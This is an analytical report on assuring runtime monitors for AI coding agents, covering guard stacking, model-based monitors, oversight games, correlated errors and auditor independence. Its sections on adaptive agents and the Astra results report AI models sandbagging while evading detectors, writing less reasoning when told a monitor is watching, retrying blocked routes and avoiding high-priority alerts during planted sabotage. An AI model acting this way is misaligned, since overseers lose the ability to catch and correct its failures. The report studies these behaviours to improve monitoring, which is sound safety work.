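Stacking monitors works better when they check different things. The Dstl templates combine three guards, covering the system's environment, its health and its behaviour. A delivery robot might have one guard that checks for heavy rain, another that checks for a failed camera and a third that checks its speed near people. The templates also call for a justification of how the guards fit together, because three good guards can still miss a failure that none of them covers. For example, none would react if the robot misread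 a sign in good weather, with a working camera and at a safe speed.

Even a stack of varied monitors doesn't automatically provide high assurance. The company would have to measure how often the whole stack misses the failures its agent actually produces. That means assessing the stack as a single, complicated monitor, which needs as much evidence as any other.

### When the watched system adapts

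Unlike a reactor that its protection system has shut down, an AI agent may well look for another way to finish a task after a monitor blocks its first attempt, even without hostile intent. The monitor's miss rate for a single action therefore understates the risk from a persistent agent. If a monitor misses 17% of dangerous actions and the agent tries three different routes to the same dangerous result, the chance that at least one gets through is about 43%. This assumes that the monitor is equally likely to miss each attempt, regardless of whether it blocked earlier ones.

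Learning makes this worse, because a system that is rewarded when the monitor raises no alarm will tend to learn whatever avoids alarms. That can be good behaviour or bad behaviour that the monitor can't recognise. Alarms become less frequent either way, so the company can't tell from them which one the system has learned. People who misuse an AI system adapt in a similar way, by repeating whatever worked last time.

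A miss rate measured before a system adapted is weak evidence afterwards, however large the test was. The company therefore needs to measure how often the monitor fails against people or programs that search for its gaps. The company can also rely less on the monitor by limiting what the system can access. An agent that is never given the password to the live database can't learn to persuade a monitor to let it use that password, although it might still find it elsewhere.

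The argument for weak monitors is weakest when the watched system adapts to its monitor. The monitor's value still depends on its miss rate, but the miss rate now depends partly on what the system has learned about the monitor.

### When there is no level to compare against

Most AI models have no achieved assurance level, so a company could use a single page of test results to defend almost any monitor as better assured than the model it watches. This comparison would not show whether the system is safe.

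Bloomfield and Rushby's 2025 paper calls for AI-based checkers that are "demonstrably more reliable than the systems they monitor". This aim is reasonable but difficult to turn into a requirement, because engineers measure an agent's reliability in failures per task and a monitor's in misses per failure. If an agent fails on one task in 1,000 and its monitor misses 17% of those failures, it isn't clear which is more reliable, yet the monitor removes most of the risk. A monitor could also be more reliable than a very unreliable agent on any measure and still leave far too much risk for a hospital.

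The required level depends on the harm, so it doesn't have this problem. Bloomfield and Rushby say that when an AI system has a specific purpose, such as logistics, engineers can identify its hazards and determine how dependable it must be. A general-purpose model has no single required level, since the same agent might tidy holiday photographs and edit patient records. The company would have to set a level for each use or apply the level for the most dangerous use to all of them. A monitor with a modest test record could then be good enough for the photographs but not for the patient records, regardless of what is known about the agent.

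### Guards around the AI, or assurance of the AI itself

How much a monitor has to do depends on how far anyone can assure the AI it monitors. Bloomfield and Rushby describe two positions. In the "dependability" perspective, engineers should trust a critical component only if they understand its behaviour almost completely. They can't understand a neural network that well, so they should trust it as little as possible and put simpler guards around it. In the "trustworthy" perspective, developers try to assure the AI itself. Bloomfield and Rushby favour guards, and in 2025 they summed up the choice as "safe use of AI" against "safe AI". But they see a spectrum between the two positions and accept that many systems need elements of both.

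A serious objection to guards is that many of them need AI too. Bloomfield and Rushby set out this problem themselves in *Models are Central to AI Assurance* (2024). Any system that interacts with the world needs an accurate model of it, but a self-driving car builds its model with machine learning, and on the dependability view nobody can assure that model's accuracy. A guard that stops the car from hitting pedestrians has to know where the pedestrians are. If it finds them with another neural network, the car's designers have moved the unassured component from the driving system into the guard.

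Bloomfield and Rushby reply that engineers can still reduce the trust they place in the guard's perception by building it differently from the main system's, adding further layers of defence, and restricting the car to narrow, well-described conditions in which perception is easier. Once the guard has a model of the world, conventional software can calculate whether an action is safe. This is a good reply, since finding pedestrians is a smaller job than driving, but it is incomplete. The benefit of building the two perception systems differently depends on how often they fail together, and Bloomfield and Rushby themselves doubt that engineers can validate independence. The guard's perception would still need some assurance of its own, which the other position tries to provide.

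Bloomfield and Rushby object to assuring the AI itself mainly because its faults are too many and too rare. They argue that everything a language model produces is in a sense a hallucination, and that training only suppresses the harmful and useless ones. If a model has a million separate defects, and each causes a failure once in a billion tasks, together they cause one failure in 1,000 tasks. Fixing 10,000 of them lowers the failure rate by only 1%. Bloomfield and Rushby expect the same difficulty with safeguards inside the model, such as training it to refuse dangerous requests, because that training is also imperfect.

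One argument for assuring the model is that its defects may share causes. One change in training might then remove thousands of faults at once, and researchers may learn enough about how models work to find those causes. But this is a hope about future research and gives a company no evidence about the model it has today. A better argument is that guards can't cover everything. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that for open-ended office work or programming it is hard even to specify a correct result, so much of the quality of the work has to come from the model. They also note that some harms come from what a model can do rather than from its failures. If a model correctly explains to a terrorist how to make a weapon, it hasn't malfunctioned, and a guard that looks only for errors would let the answer through.

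The 2025 paper isn't entirely consistent about how much improving the model itself matters. It calls internal tuning "welcome and necessary" but insufficient, yet ends by urging people to stop trying to make AI safe by aligning models. The first position is easier to defend because a better model leaves fewer failures for the guard to catch, though the guard then needs retesting.

Neither position supports relying on a weak monitor. People who favour guards want to trust the guard instead of the AI, so they need more assurance for the guard. People who want to assure the AI need that assurance before they can treat the monitor as an extra. For a coding agent, whether to use ordinary software or an AI model probably depends on what each check involves. Ordinary software can withhold a password or enforce a spending limit, and engineers can assure it to a high level. Deciding whether a user's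 remark gave permission to overwrite a shared project requires understanding the conversation, so the company will probably have to use an AI model for that check and find evidence that the model does it well enough.

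## Monitors that are themselves AI models

A spending limit can be written in one line of code, but most of a coding agent's actions are harder to judge. Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live*, which introduces the company's own monitor for coding agents, gives the example of an agent installing a software package. The same command may be what the task needs or may download malicious code, and only the context shows which. A rule against all installations would stop ordinary work. A list of approved packages would be better, but the agent could still send files to the wrong place without installing anything. Whether that is a leak depends on how sensitive the files are, who can read them at the destination and whether the user agreed to the transfer.

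Developers therefore use a second language model to judge the first. Fixed rules still approve or reject 55% of the actions in Apollo's own traffic, including most read-only commands, and the second model judges the rest.

### What the monitor reads

The model-based monitor that needs the least compute is a text classifier, a small model that developers train on labelled examples to score text. It might estimate the chance that a web page contains hidden instructions for the agent. A classifier can check everything that passes through a system, but it usually has little information about the task.

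A larger language model can read the transcript of a whole session and follow written instructions about what to look for. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's latest model, describes three versions that the company tests. An action-only monitor receives the user's inputs, the agent's actions and their results. A reasoning-only monitor receives the inputs and the agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it acts or answers. A full-context monitor receives all of this.

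A probe reads activations, the numbers that a neural network computes internally. Developers record these numbers when the model behaves well and when it behaves badly, then train a small classifier to tell the two apart. The probe needs little extra computation because the watched model has already done most of it, and it could work even when the model writes no reasoning. But it needs access to the model's activations, which outside suppliers rarely have, and developers have to train and test it again for each new model. A probe may also have learned to detect something that merely accompanied bad behaviour in the training examples. OpenAI lists activation monitoring among the alternatives it is investigating.

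| Monitor | What it receives | Cost | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | One message, command or web page | Low | Harm that depends on the rest of the session |
| Action-only model | Inputs, actions and results | A model call for each check | Bad intentions behind ordinary actions |
| Reasoning-only model | Inputs and written reasoning | Grows with the length of the reasoning | Anything the agent does without writing about it |
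| Full-context model | All of the above | Highest, because it reads the most | Deliberate failures that look like honest mistakes |
| Activation probe | Numbers inside the watched model | Low to run, but needs training for each model | Failures unlike its training examples |

A monitor that blocks actions has to decide within seconds, often before a pattern is visible. Apollo Research's *Technical Details for Teams* describes "trailing" monitors that periodically score a stretch of the session instead. They suit problems that develop over several steps.

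### Apollo's figures for Watcher

Watcher Live, Apollo's blocking monitor, has three stages, starting with fixed rules. If the rules don't determine whether to block an action, a small, fast model evaluates it. This model passes about 6% of all actions to a larger model, which makes the final decision. Both models score severity from 1 (entirely harmless) to 10 (catastrophic for the organisation), with a default threshold of 6. In everyday use, Watcher blocks fewer than one action in 1,000.

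Apollo Research measured the monitor's error rates by planting failures of chosen severities in recordings of real sessions, which gave 1,965 actions from 900 sessions. The default version missed 7.1% of the high-severity failures (scores of 8 to 10) and blocked none of the harmless actions (scores of 1 to 3). It adds an estimated 3–5% to the cost of running the agent and 6–8% to the time. A cheaper version missed 11.6% of the high-severity failures, blocked fewer than 1% of the harmless actions, and adds 1–3% to the cost.

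Few suppliers publish this much detail, but the figures leave out severities 4 to 7, where most of the difficult decisions are. Severity 7 includes an agent overwriting the main branch of a shared project. Apollo thinks a careful user would want to stop this even in low-stakes work, but the published rates don't show how often Watcher stops it. Since Watcher caught every failure of severity 9 or 10, all its high-severity misses were at severity 8. If severities 8, 9 and 10 were equally common in the test, Watcher missed about one in five failures at severity 8.

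Apollo also tuned the instructions, models and thresholds to get the best results on its own evaluations, and monitors usually do somewhat worse on new cases than on those used for tuning. The test produced no false alarms, but if it contained about 590 harmless actions, as it would with an even spread over the ten levels, the true rate could still be 0.5%, or 5,000 wrong blocks per million harmless actions. The low number of blocks in everyday use suggests that the true rate is lower.

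False alarm rates also depend on whether the monitor judges whole runs or single actions. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026) from METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, the monitor scores a whole run, and METR sets the threshold so that it flags 5% of innocent runs. Auto mode's 0.4% rate applies to single actions, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Over a session of 200 acceptable actions, a monitor with a 0.4% rate would have a 55% chance of raising at least one false alarm, if its errors were independent.

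### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

A company that checks every action an agent takes will want a cheap monitor, which often means a less capable model than the agent. When the agent runs on the most capable model in existence, no stronger model can monitor it. AI researchers use the term "scalable oversight" for the general problem of supervising a system that may be better at the task than its supervisor.

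In *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, an early experiment, Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) had people answer difficult questions with the help of an unreliable chatbot. The people did substantially better with the chatbot than alone, and also better than the chatbot alone, so they could evidently use some of its knowledge without accepting all of its mistakes. This gave some grounds for optimism, although the chatbot was not trying to mislead them.

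Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, studied what happens when the stronger model does try. They had language models play four games in which one side tries to defeat oversight and the other tries to prevent this. From the results they gave each model two Elo ratings per game, one as attacker and one as overseer. Elo ratings come from chess and predict the chance of winning from the difference between two players:

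P(overseer wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_A − E_O)/400))

Here E_A is the attacker's rating in the game and E_O is the overseer's. An overseer rated 400 points below the attacker would win about one game in 11.

A model's rating in a game is not the same as its general ability, for which Engels and colleagues used scores from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. They expected ability to make no difference below some minimum, then to improve play steadily, and finally to stop helping once a model played as well as possible. A simple counting game showed this pattern. In the four oversight games, the effect of ability varied a lot, and so did the overseer's prospects against an attacker 400 points stronger in general ability:

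| Game | What the attacker does | What the overseer does | Overseer's estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two debaters argue for opposite answers | Picks the correct answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | One player secretly eliminates the others | Five players try to identify the culprit | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Hides a flaw in a program | Inspects the program for hidden behaviour | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Tries to escape from a fictional AI company | Tries to keep the AI contained | 9.4% |

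The result for debate is less impressive than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

These estimates already include help from intermediate models. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted overseer of the next. Smaller gaps between models make each step easier, but every step has to succeed. If each of four steps had an 80% chance of success, all four would succeed only 41% of the time. Engels and colleagues calculated the number of steps that gives the best overall chance of success, and the table shows the success rate for that number.

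These results don't show that a weak monitor misses 90% of a coding agent's failures. Prompts told the attackers to deceive, whereas most of the incidents in Anthropic's log were honest mistakes. The games were also much simpler than real work, and the models are now more than a year old. The differences between the games are more informative. In debate, more capable judges did better while more capable debaters did not, so improving the overseer helped. In Backdoor Code, ability helped the attacker more than the overseer, although stronger attackers were better only at writing flaws that worked, not at hiding them.

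The results suggest that developers can choose tasks and rules that favour the overseer.

### Models that make the same mistakes

Even a capable monitor adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, set out to measure how similar models' mistakes are. Simple agreement is misleading, because two accurate models will agree most of the time just by being right. Their measure therefore subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

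κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90% of questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, for an expected agreement of 82%. If they are actually both right or both wrong on 91%, κ is 0.5. A κ of zero would mean that they agree no more often than expected by chance. The full version of κ also uses the probabilities the models assign to each answer, and it counts two different wrong answers as disagreement.

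Goel and colleagues asked nine models to judge the answers of 39 others on 8,707 questions, without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. This was partly because the similar models were often more accurate, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although the Qwen model scored 41% on the multiple-choice tests and the Llama model 51%.

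Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied a larger group of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of four-option questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% by chance. On another set, with up to ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%.

Suppose an agent and its monitor each answer 80% of four-option questions correctly, and the monitor accepts an answer only if it would have given the same one. If their errors are independent, the monitor is wrong on 20% of the questions the agent gets wrong and picks the same wrong option on a third of those, so it accepts 6.7% of the agent's wrong answers. If the two models instead pick the same wrong option 60% of the time when both are wrong, this miss rate is 12%. If the agent's errors are also concentrated on hard questions, so that the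 monitor is wrong on half of the questions the agent gets wrong, the miss rate rises to 30%, even though the monitor's accuracy on the whole test is still 80%.

A weaker monitor also flags correct answers that it would have got wrong itself. Kim and colleagues found that judges overrated models less accurate than themselves and underrated more accurate ones.

Kim and colleagues found that buying a monitor from a different developer makes it only a little more independent. After they allowed for accuracy and other factors, models from the same developer agreed on wrong answers more often than models from different developers, by about seven percentage points on one set of questions and two on the other. This was only a small part of the amount by which agreement exceeded chance. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of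 the questions they both got wrong.

Both studies found that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues saw this among 130 models, even when they compared only models from different developers. Using a more accurate monitor could therefore lower its overall error rate while increasing the share of its errors that the agent also makes.

These studies used multiple-choice questions and models from 2025 or earlier, and a monitor doesn't usually repeat the agent's work. But it may have to answer a question that the agent has already got wrong. Most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined came from treating a user's remark as consent, and the agent may have read the remark in the same way. In Littlewood and Miller's formula, such shared misreadings make the covariance positive. A claim that a monitor is independent therefore needs a measurement of how often it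 misses this agent's own mistakes. (Outside assessors who use AI agents in their own work have the same problem.)

Differences between models can also be useful. Goel and colleagues trained larger models on the answers of smaller ones that had already learned the task. The larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, compared with 79.2% for the smaller models. The gains were larger when the two models had made different mistakes before this training. This suggests choosing a monitor that has knowledge the agent lacks, even if the monitor is weaker overall.

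### How much written reasoning reveals

An agent that deletes a failing test might be removing an obsolete file or hiding a fault in its own work. The action is the same in both cases, but the agent's written reasoning may show why it deleted the test. Researchers use the term "monitorability" for how much a monitor can learn about such things from a model's reasoning.

*Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) describes three kinds of test that Guan and colleagues developed. In the first, researchers change the model's input, such as by adding a hint, and check whether a monitor can find the change's influence in the reasoning. In the second, the model solves a problem and the monitor looks for the steps that led to the correct answer. In the third, researchers already know something about the model's behaviour, such as whether it cheated on a coding task with no honest solution, and check whether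 the monitor can detect it.

*The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026), which used these tests on 12 models, scored the third kind by combining the two error rates:

score = √((1 − miss rate) × (1 − false alarm rate))

A monitor that flags everything or nothing scores zero. One that misses 10% of failures and flags 60% of acceptable behaviour scores 0.6, the same as one that misses 60% of failures and flags 10% of acceptable behaviour. A hospital and a web designer would choose differently between these two, so the score is better for comparing models than for deciding whether a monitor is good enough.

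Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, measured whether a person could follow a model's reasoning and whether that reasoning contained everything a person would need to reach the same answer. The frontier models they tested did well on both measures. They warn that their method can't replace tests with models that deliberately try to evade monitoring. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a position paper, points out that nobody knows how much monitorability is enough for safety in a given field.

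### The decline in GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported that the company's new flagship model was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's reasoning was less likely to contain incriminating information. The decline also affected full-context monitors, which read more than the reasoning and which OpenAI uses for Astra in practice. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that full-context monitorability was significantly lower at most output lengths.

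One likely reason is that Astra can control what it writes. OpenAI gave models instructions about their reasoning, such as to alternate capital and small letters throughout. In reasoning of roughly 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text), Astra complied 60.9% of the time and Sol 16.1%. *The First Few Tokens Matter* found that whether such control makes a model harder to monitor depends on the type of instruction and the type of test.

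Astra can also solve harder maths problems than Sol without writing out its reasoning. The UK's AI Security Institute estimated that Astra could solve half of the problems that take a person 30.9 minutes this way, while Sol could solve half of those that take 3.6 minutes. The institute cautions that Astra may have seen some of the problems in training, and it did not test whether Astra evades monitors in practice.

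In one experiment, OpenAI instructed Astra to attack a planted target on an isolated system. When the instructions didn't mention monitoring, a reasoning-only monitor caught every successful attack. When they mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, Astra wrote much less reasoning and the monitor caught substantially fewer attacks, although nobody had told Astra to hide anything. Some successful attacks came with no written reasoning. A full-context monitor still caught every one, because the attack itself was visible in the commands.

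Sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test, was much harder to detect. A deliberately wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake and leaves no suspicious command behind. When OpenAI told Astra and Sol to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, both lowered their accuracy from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a reasoning-only monitor designed to spot sandbagging still caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors, but fewer than 11% of Astra's. The first layer of OpenAI's production monitor, which received the whole transcript, caught almost none from either model, even without instructions to evade it. On a set of coding tasks, it caught fewer than half of Astra's deliberate failures, and 2.1% when Astra was trying to evade it.

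OpenAI found a limit to this evasion. When it gave Astra secret maths problems too hard to solve without written reasoning, a full-context monitor noticed every time. OpenAI concludes that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. *Astra is hard to monitor* objects that a model can use its reasoning to advance a harmful plan without revealing it. For example, an agent preparing to steal data could openly work out which servers hold the customer records, as any administrator might.

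Most of these results come from experiments in which OpenAI told the model to misbehave. OpenAI reports that Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security restrictions. In a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The decline in monitorability makes this difference harder to interpret. If Sol misbehaved 1,000 times and the monitor caught 90%, there would be 900 flags. Astra could get 450 by misbehaving half as often, or by misbehaving just as often while the monitor caught only 45%. The first explanation is more likely where misbehaviour shows up in actions, but the number of flags alone isn't enough to tell which is correct.

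OpenAI attributes the decline to Astra's greater ability, while *Astra is hard to monitor* argues that the decline is too large for ability to be the whole explanation. Astra also uses a limited form of a technique that repeats some of the network's internal computation, which lets a model do more before it writes anything. OpenAI believes this has had little effect so far. Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new, more efficient AI architecture* (2026) reported that safety experts were more worried that competitors would copy the technique and extend it. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

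A monitor that detected sandbagging almost perfectly in one model missed about nine in ten cases in the next. Terrosi and colleagues found a smaller drop in performance when they retrained a driving network and left its monitor unchanged.

### What would support an assurance level

By miss rate alone, Watcher's 7.1% would fit SIL 1, the lowest industrial safety level, which corresponds to a probability of failure on demand between one in 100 and one in ten. Auto mode's 17% would be too high. But a SIL also requires evidence about how engineers specified, built and checked the system, and the failure rate has to apply to the demands the system will meet in use. A test set of planted failures can't show that on its own, especially if the supplier also used it for tuning.

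To justify even this modest level, a company would need to make a narrow claim, such as that a particular version of the monitor, at a fixed threshold, stops at least 90% of attempts by a particular version of the agent to delete or leak production data. As in the earlier example, about 30 representative attempts would be enough if the monitor missed none, but if it missed 7% of them, the company would need several hundred.

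Some of the failures used to test the monitor should be the agent's own mistakes. The company would have to find these without the monitor, for example from user complaints or by reviewing a random sample of sessions. It could then compare how often the monitor misses them with how often it misses failures that testers planted. If the monitor misses a much larger share of the agent's own mistakes, the two models probably share blind spots.

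After the results for Astra, the company should repeat the test without the written reasoning. If the miss rate rises from 5% to 40%, the claim depends on the agent continuing to write down what it is doing. Testers should then try to evade the monitor, with and without telling the agent about it.

An alarm also has to reach someone who can act on it. OpenAI's production monitor gives each problem a priority, and only the highest priority pages the security team. In tests with planted sabotage, Astra sometimes avoided that priority. If the harm would be done before anyone read a less urgent alert, the test should count the alert as a miss.

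Statistical methods can help set the threshold. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) uses conformal methods to obtain formal guarantees for overseeing agents. The simplest conformal method starts with a set of known failures and the monitor's score for each. Suppose there are 99 failures, and the company flags everything that scores at least as high as the fifth-lowest of them. If new failures resemble the old ones, a new failure is equally likely to fall anywhere in the ranking, so the chance that it scores too low to be flagged is at most 5 in 100. This works whatever model produces the scores, but an agent that learns to write less, or a new agent with different weaknesses, breaks the assumption that new failures resemble old ones. To guarantee a miss rate of at most one in 1,000, the company would need at least 999 known failures.

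The company would have to repeat much of this work after every change to the agent or the monitor. Watcher's customers can replace its models and thresholds, and Apollo Research expects the monitor to improve automatically as the underlying models do. A company could keep the same versions for as long as a claim has to hold, but it would miss those improvements.

Because agents change every few months, a company could perhaps collect enough evidence to support a miss rate of one in ten, or one in 100 with great effort. Most companies could not support a claim of one in 1,000 or better. If the possible harm calls for a lower miss rate than the company can demonstrate, ordinary software would have to provide the remaining assurance.

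## What makes a monitor independent

A company that collects evidence about its own monitor has an interest in the result. An outsider has less reason to overstate how well the monitor works, but may still depend on the company for test data, permission to publish or the next contract. Engineering standards divide independence into parts that people can check separately. Pollution audits in India provide the best evidence on how much financial dependence matters.

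### Technical, managerial and financial independence

IEEE 1012, an engineering association's standard for checking systems and software, describes three kinds of independence. Technical independence means that the people who check a system did not help to build it. They form their own view of what it should do and use their own tools where they can. Managerial independence means that they belong to an organisation separate from the developer's, decide for themselves what to examine and when, and can report their findings without pressure to soften them. Financial independence means that the developer doesn't control their budget and so can't end an awkward investigation by cutting its funding.

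A monitor can have technical, managerial or financial independence without the other two. Suppose an AI company wants someone to check the classifier that approves its coding agent's actions. An engineer who has never worked on the classifier and writes her own tests would be technically independent, even if the head of the classifier project pays for her time and decides which tests she may run. A review group that answers only to the company's directors and chooses its own tests and timetable would be managerially independent, even if its members designed the classifier and it relies on money that the project can withdraw. A university group funded by a charity would be financially independent, even if it helped design the classifier, uses the company's test set and examines only what the company allows.

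The same distinctions apply to runtime monitors. Auto mode has none of the three kinds of independence from the agent it watches, because Anthropic builds, instructs and pays for both. The customer who runs the agent pays for Apollo Research's Watcher, which creates a better incentive because that customer suffers when Watcher misses something. But Watcher would lose some technical independence if it ran on a model from the agent's developer, and even another company's model would probably make some of the same mistakes as the agent.

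(IEEE 1012 uses "embedded" for checkers who belong to the developer's own staff, the weakest arrangement it describes. The embedded evaluators that AI companies began to invite in 2026 are outsiders.)

### Grades of separation

IEC 61508, the industrial standard that defines the SILs, sets three levels of independence for assessors. An independent person took no part in the work under assessment and has no direct responsibility for it, but may belong to the same department as the people who did it. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. An independent organisation also has separate management and resources.

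SIL 1 requires at least an independent person, SIL 2 an independent person or department, SIL 3 an independent department or organisation, and SIL 4 an independent organisation. Where there are two options, the more independent one is appropriate if the design is complex or new, or if the developers have little experience with similar designs. Most AI monitors fit that description, so a company claiming SIL 3 for one should expect to bring in an outside organisation.

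The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, a standard for bodies that inspect products and processes, sorts these bodies into three types by their connection to what they inspect. A type A body is independent of everyone who designs, makes, supplies, owns or uses the inspected items. A type B body is a separate part of a larger organisation and inspects only for that organisation, much like an AI company's internal test team. A type C body also belongs to an organisation with an interest in the inspected items, but it may inspect for outsiders as long as it keeps inspection adequately separate from the organisation's other work.

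These grades mostly describe how separate inspectors are from the work they inspect. ISO/IEC 17020 requires inspectors to resist commercial pressure, but the client can still choose and pay them. An auditing firm whose only connection to a factory is the fee it receives could therefore look fully independent. In Gujarat, such firms reported false results on a large scale.

### The Gujarat experiment

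Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has required highly polluting plants to submit a yearly audit by a certified outside firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. As safeguards, the scheme limited each audit team to 15 plants a year and each firm to three years in a row at the same plant, and the regulator could withdraw the certificate of an auditor who filed false reports. But plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

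Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the state regulator. Their sample was 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly moved about half of these onto new terms for two years, with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
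2. They paid the auditor from a central fund, at a flat rate of 45,000 rupees in the first year.
3. Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditor's readings without warning, typically about ten days later. These colleges were not allowed to audit plants of this class themselves.
4. In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely its readings matched the colleges'. The most accurate half of the auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

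Late in the second year, the colleges also made surprise visits to plants that were still on the old terms. Auditors had reported 7% of these plants above the legal limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found 59% above it. About 73% of the auditors' figures were between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Duflo and colleagues conclude that auditors made up figures that showed plants narrowly complying.

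Across all the pollutants, auditors on the old terms falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new terms cut this by 81%, to about 5%. Some audit firms worked on both sets of terms at the same time, and they were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at plants on the new terms. The improvement therefore can't have come from more honest firms joining the experiment.

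The plants on the new terms also responded by polluting less. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was lower by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants on the old terms account for part of the average effect, which falls to 0.11 if the highest 1% of readings are capped.

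Almost all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This matches how the regulator behaved, since plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest auditor. The regulator ordered a power cut or threatened closure in more than 70% of cases where a plant exceeded the limit tenfold, but in fewer than 10% where the excess was under half the limit.

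The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers introduced it everywhere at once. They argue that each change depends on the others. If nobody checked their readings, auditors could take the higher pay and audit as before. If checks were the only change, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency because they would need plants to hire them again. Assigned auditors would still have a reason to skip measurements if their fee didn't cover the cost.

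The new terms cost about $1,300 more per plant, against an estimated $7,300 of benefits from lower pollution. Duflo and colleagues call this calculation tentative and warn that a two-year experiment can't show whether the colleges would eventually collude with the auditors.

### From hundreds of plants to a few AI companies

Random assignment works best with many interchangeable auditors. Gujarat's experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year. In AI, a handful of organisations assess the models of a handful of leading companies. With four assessors and four companies, a lottery could still stop a company from choosing the most lenient assessor, but the assessors and companies would soon all know one another. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against leaving oversight to so few organisations, according to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*.

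Having few clients also makes a monitor more dependent on each one. A Gujarat team with 15 equally valuable plants would lose about 7% of its income if one left, whereas an AI assessor with two equal clients would lose half. Measures against leaks could increase this dependence. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* reported in October 2026 that one proposal under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

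An assessor also needs time to learn how an AI company works. When auditors need this kind of time, as financial auditors do to learn a client's books, Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments than the one-year terms common in simpler audits. They accept that a concentrated market can make auditors more careful of their reputations, because more depends on those reputations. But they cite recent experience in the United States and don't think this is enough without a regulator.

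Back-checks can also be used in some AI assessments. A second assessor could rerun a sample of automated tests on the same version of a monitor and compare the miss rates. It couldn't rerun a judgement such as "the safety team has enough authority", and a developer might have replaced the monitor before the second visit. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical alternative by the economist David Rahman, in which the person paying for an inspection secretly changes something and sees whether the inspector reports it. An AI company's directors could, for example, have someone plant a flaw in a test copy of the monitor. This would check the assessor's competence as well as its honesty.

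Central payment is the easiest part to copy because it doesn't need a large market. The fall in pollution is the hardest to reproduce because it happened where an honest audit could lead to a plant losing its water or power. The regulator had ordered such shutoffs at about 10% of the Gujarat plants in the year before the experiment. An American AI company that submits to a voluntary assessment has less to fear from a bad report than those plants did.

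Pressure on AI assessors will probably lead to subtler distortions than invented readings, and repeating a measurement would not reveal them. An assessor that hopes to be invited back might accept the company's list of topics, or call a failure "unexpected" when "dangerous" would be more accurate.

### Anthropic's choice of Accenture

In September 2026, Anthropic named Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says Faculty will test models and their safeguards, with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic will pay for the work directly. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such evaluations.

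Accenture was already doing other business with Anthropic. The two companies run a joint business group under a partnership they announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that this business is meant to promote Anthropic's tools to large companies. NPR found that the press releases about the evaluation deal did not address the potential conflict of interest.

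On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published an open letter on embedded evaluation, and by October it had over 200 signatures. According to AFP, the letter sets three minimum conditions for independence. Frontier AI companies should not own or govern the evaluator, the evaluator should have no other significant business with them, and it should accept no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

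Faculty appears to meet the condition on ownership, but the arrangement probably fails the second condition because a joint business group looks like significant commercial business. The letter doesn't rule out direct fees, and nothing public suggests that Faculty's fee depends on its findings. But in Gujarat, auditors also had to think about whether the plant would hire them again. Anyone outside the two companies would find it hard to judge whether a renewed contract counts as a "reward" for a favourable report.

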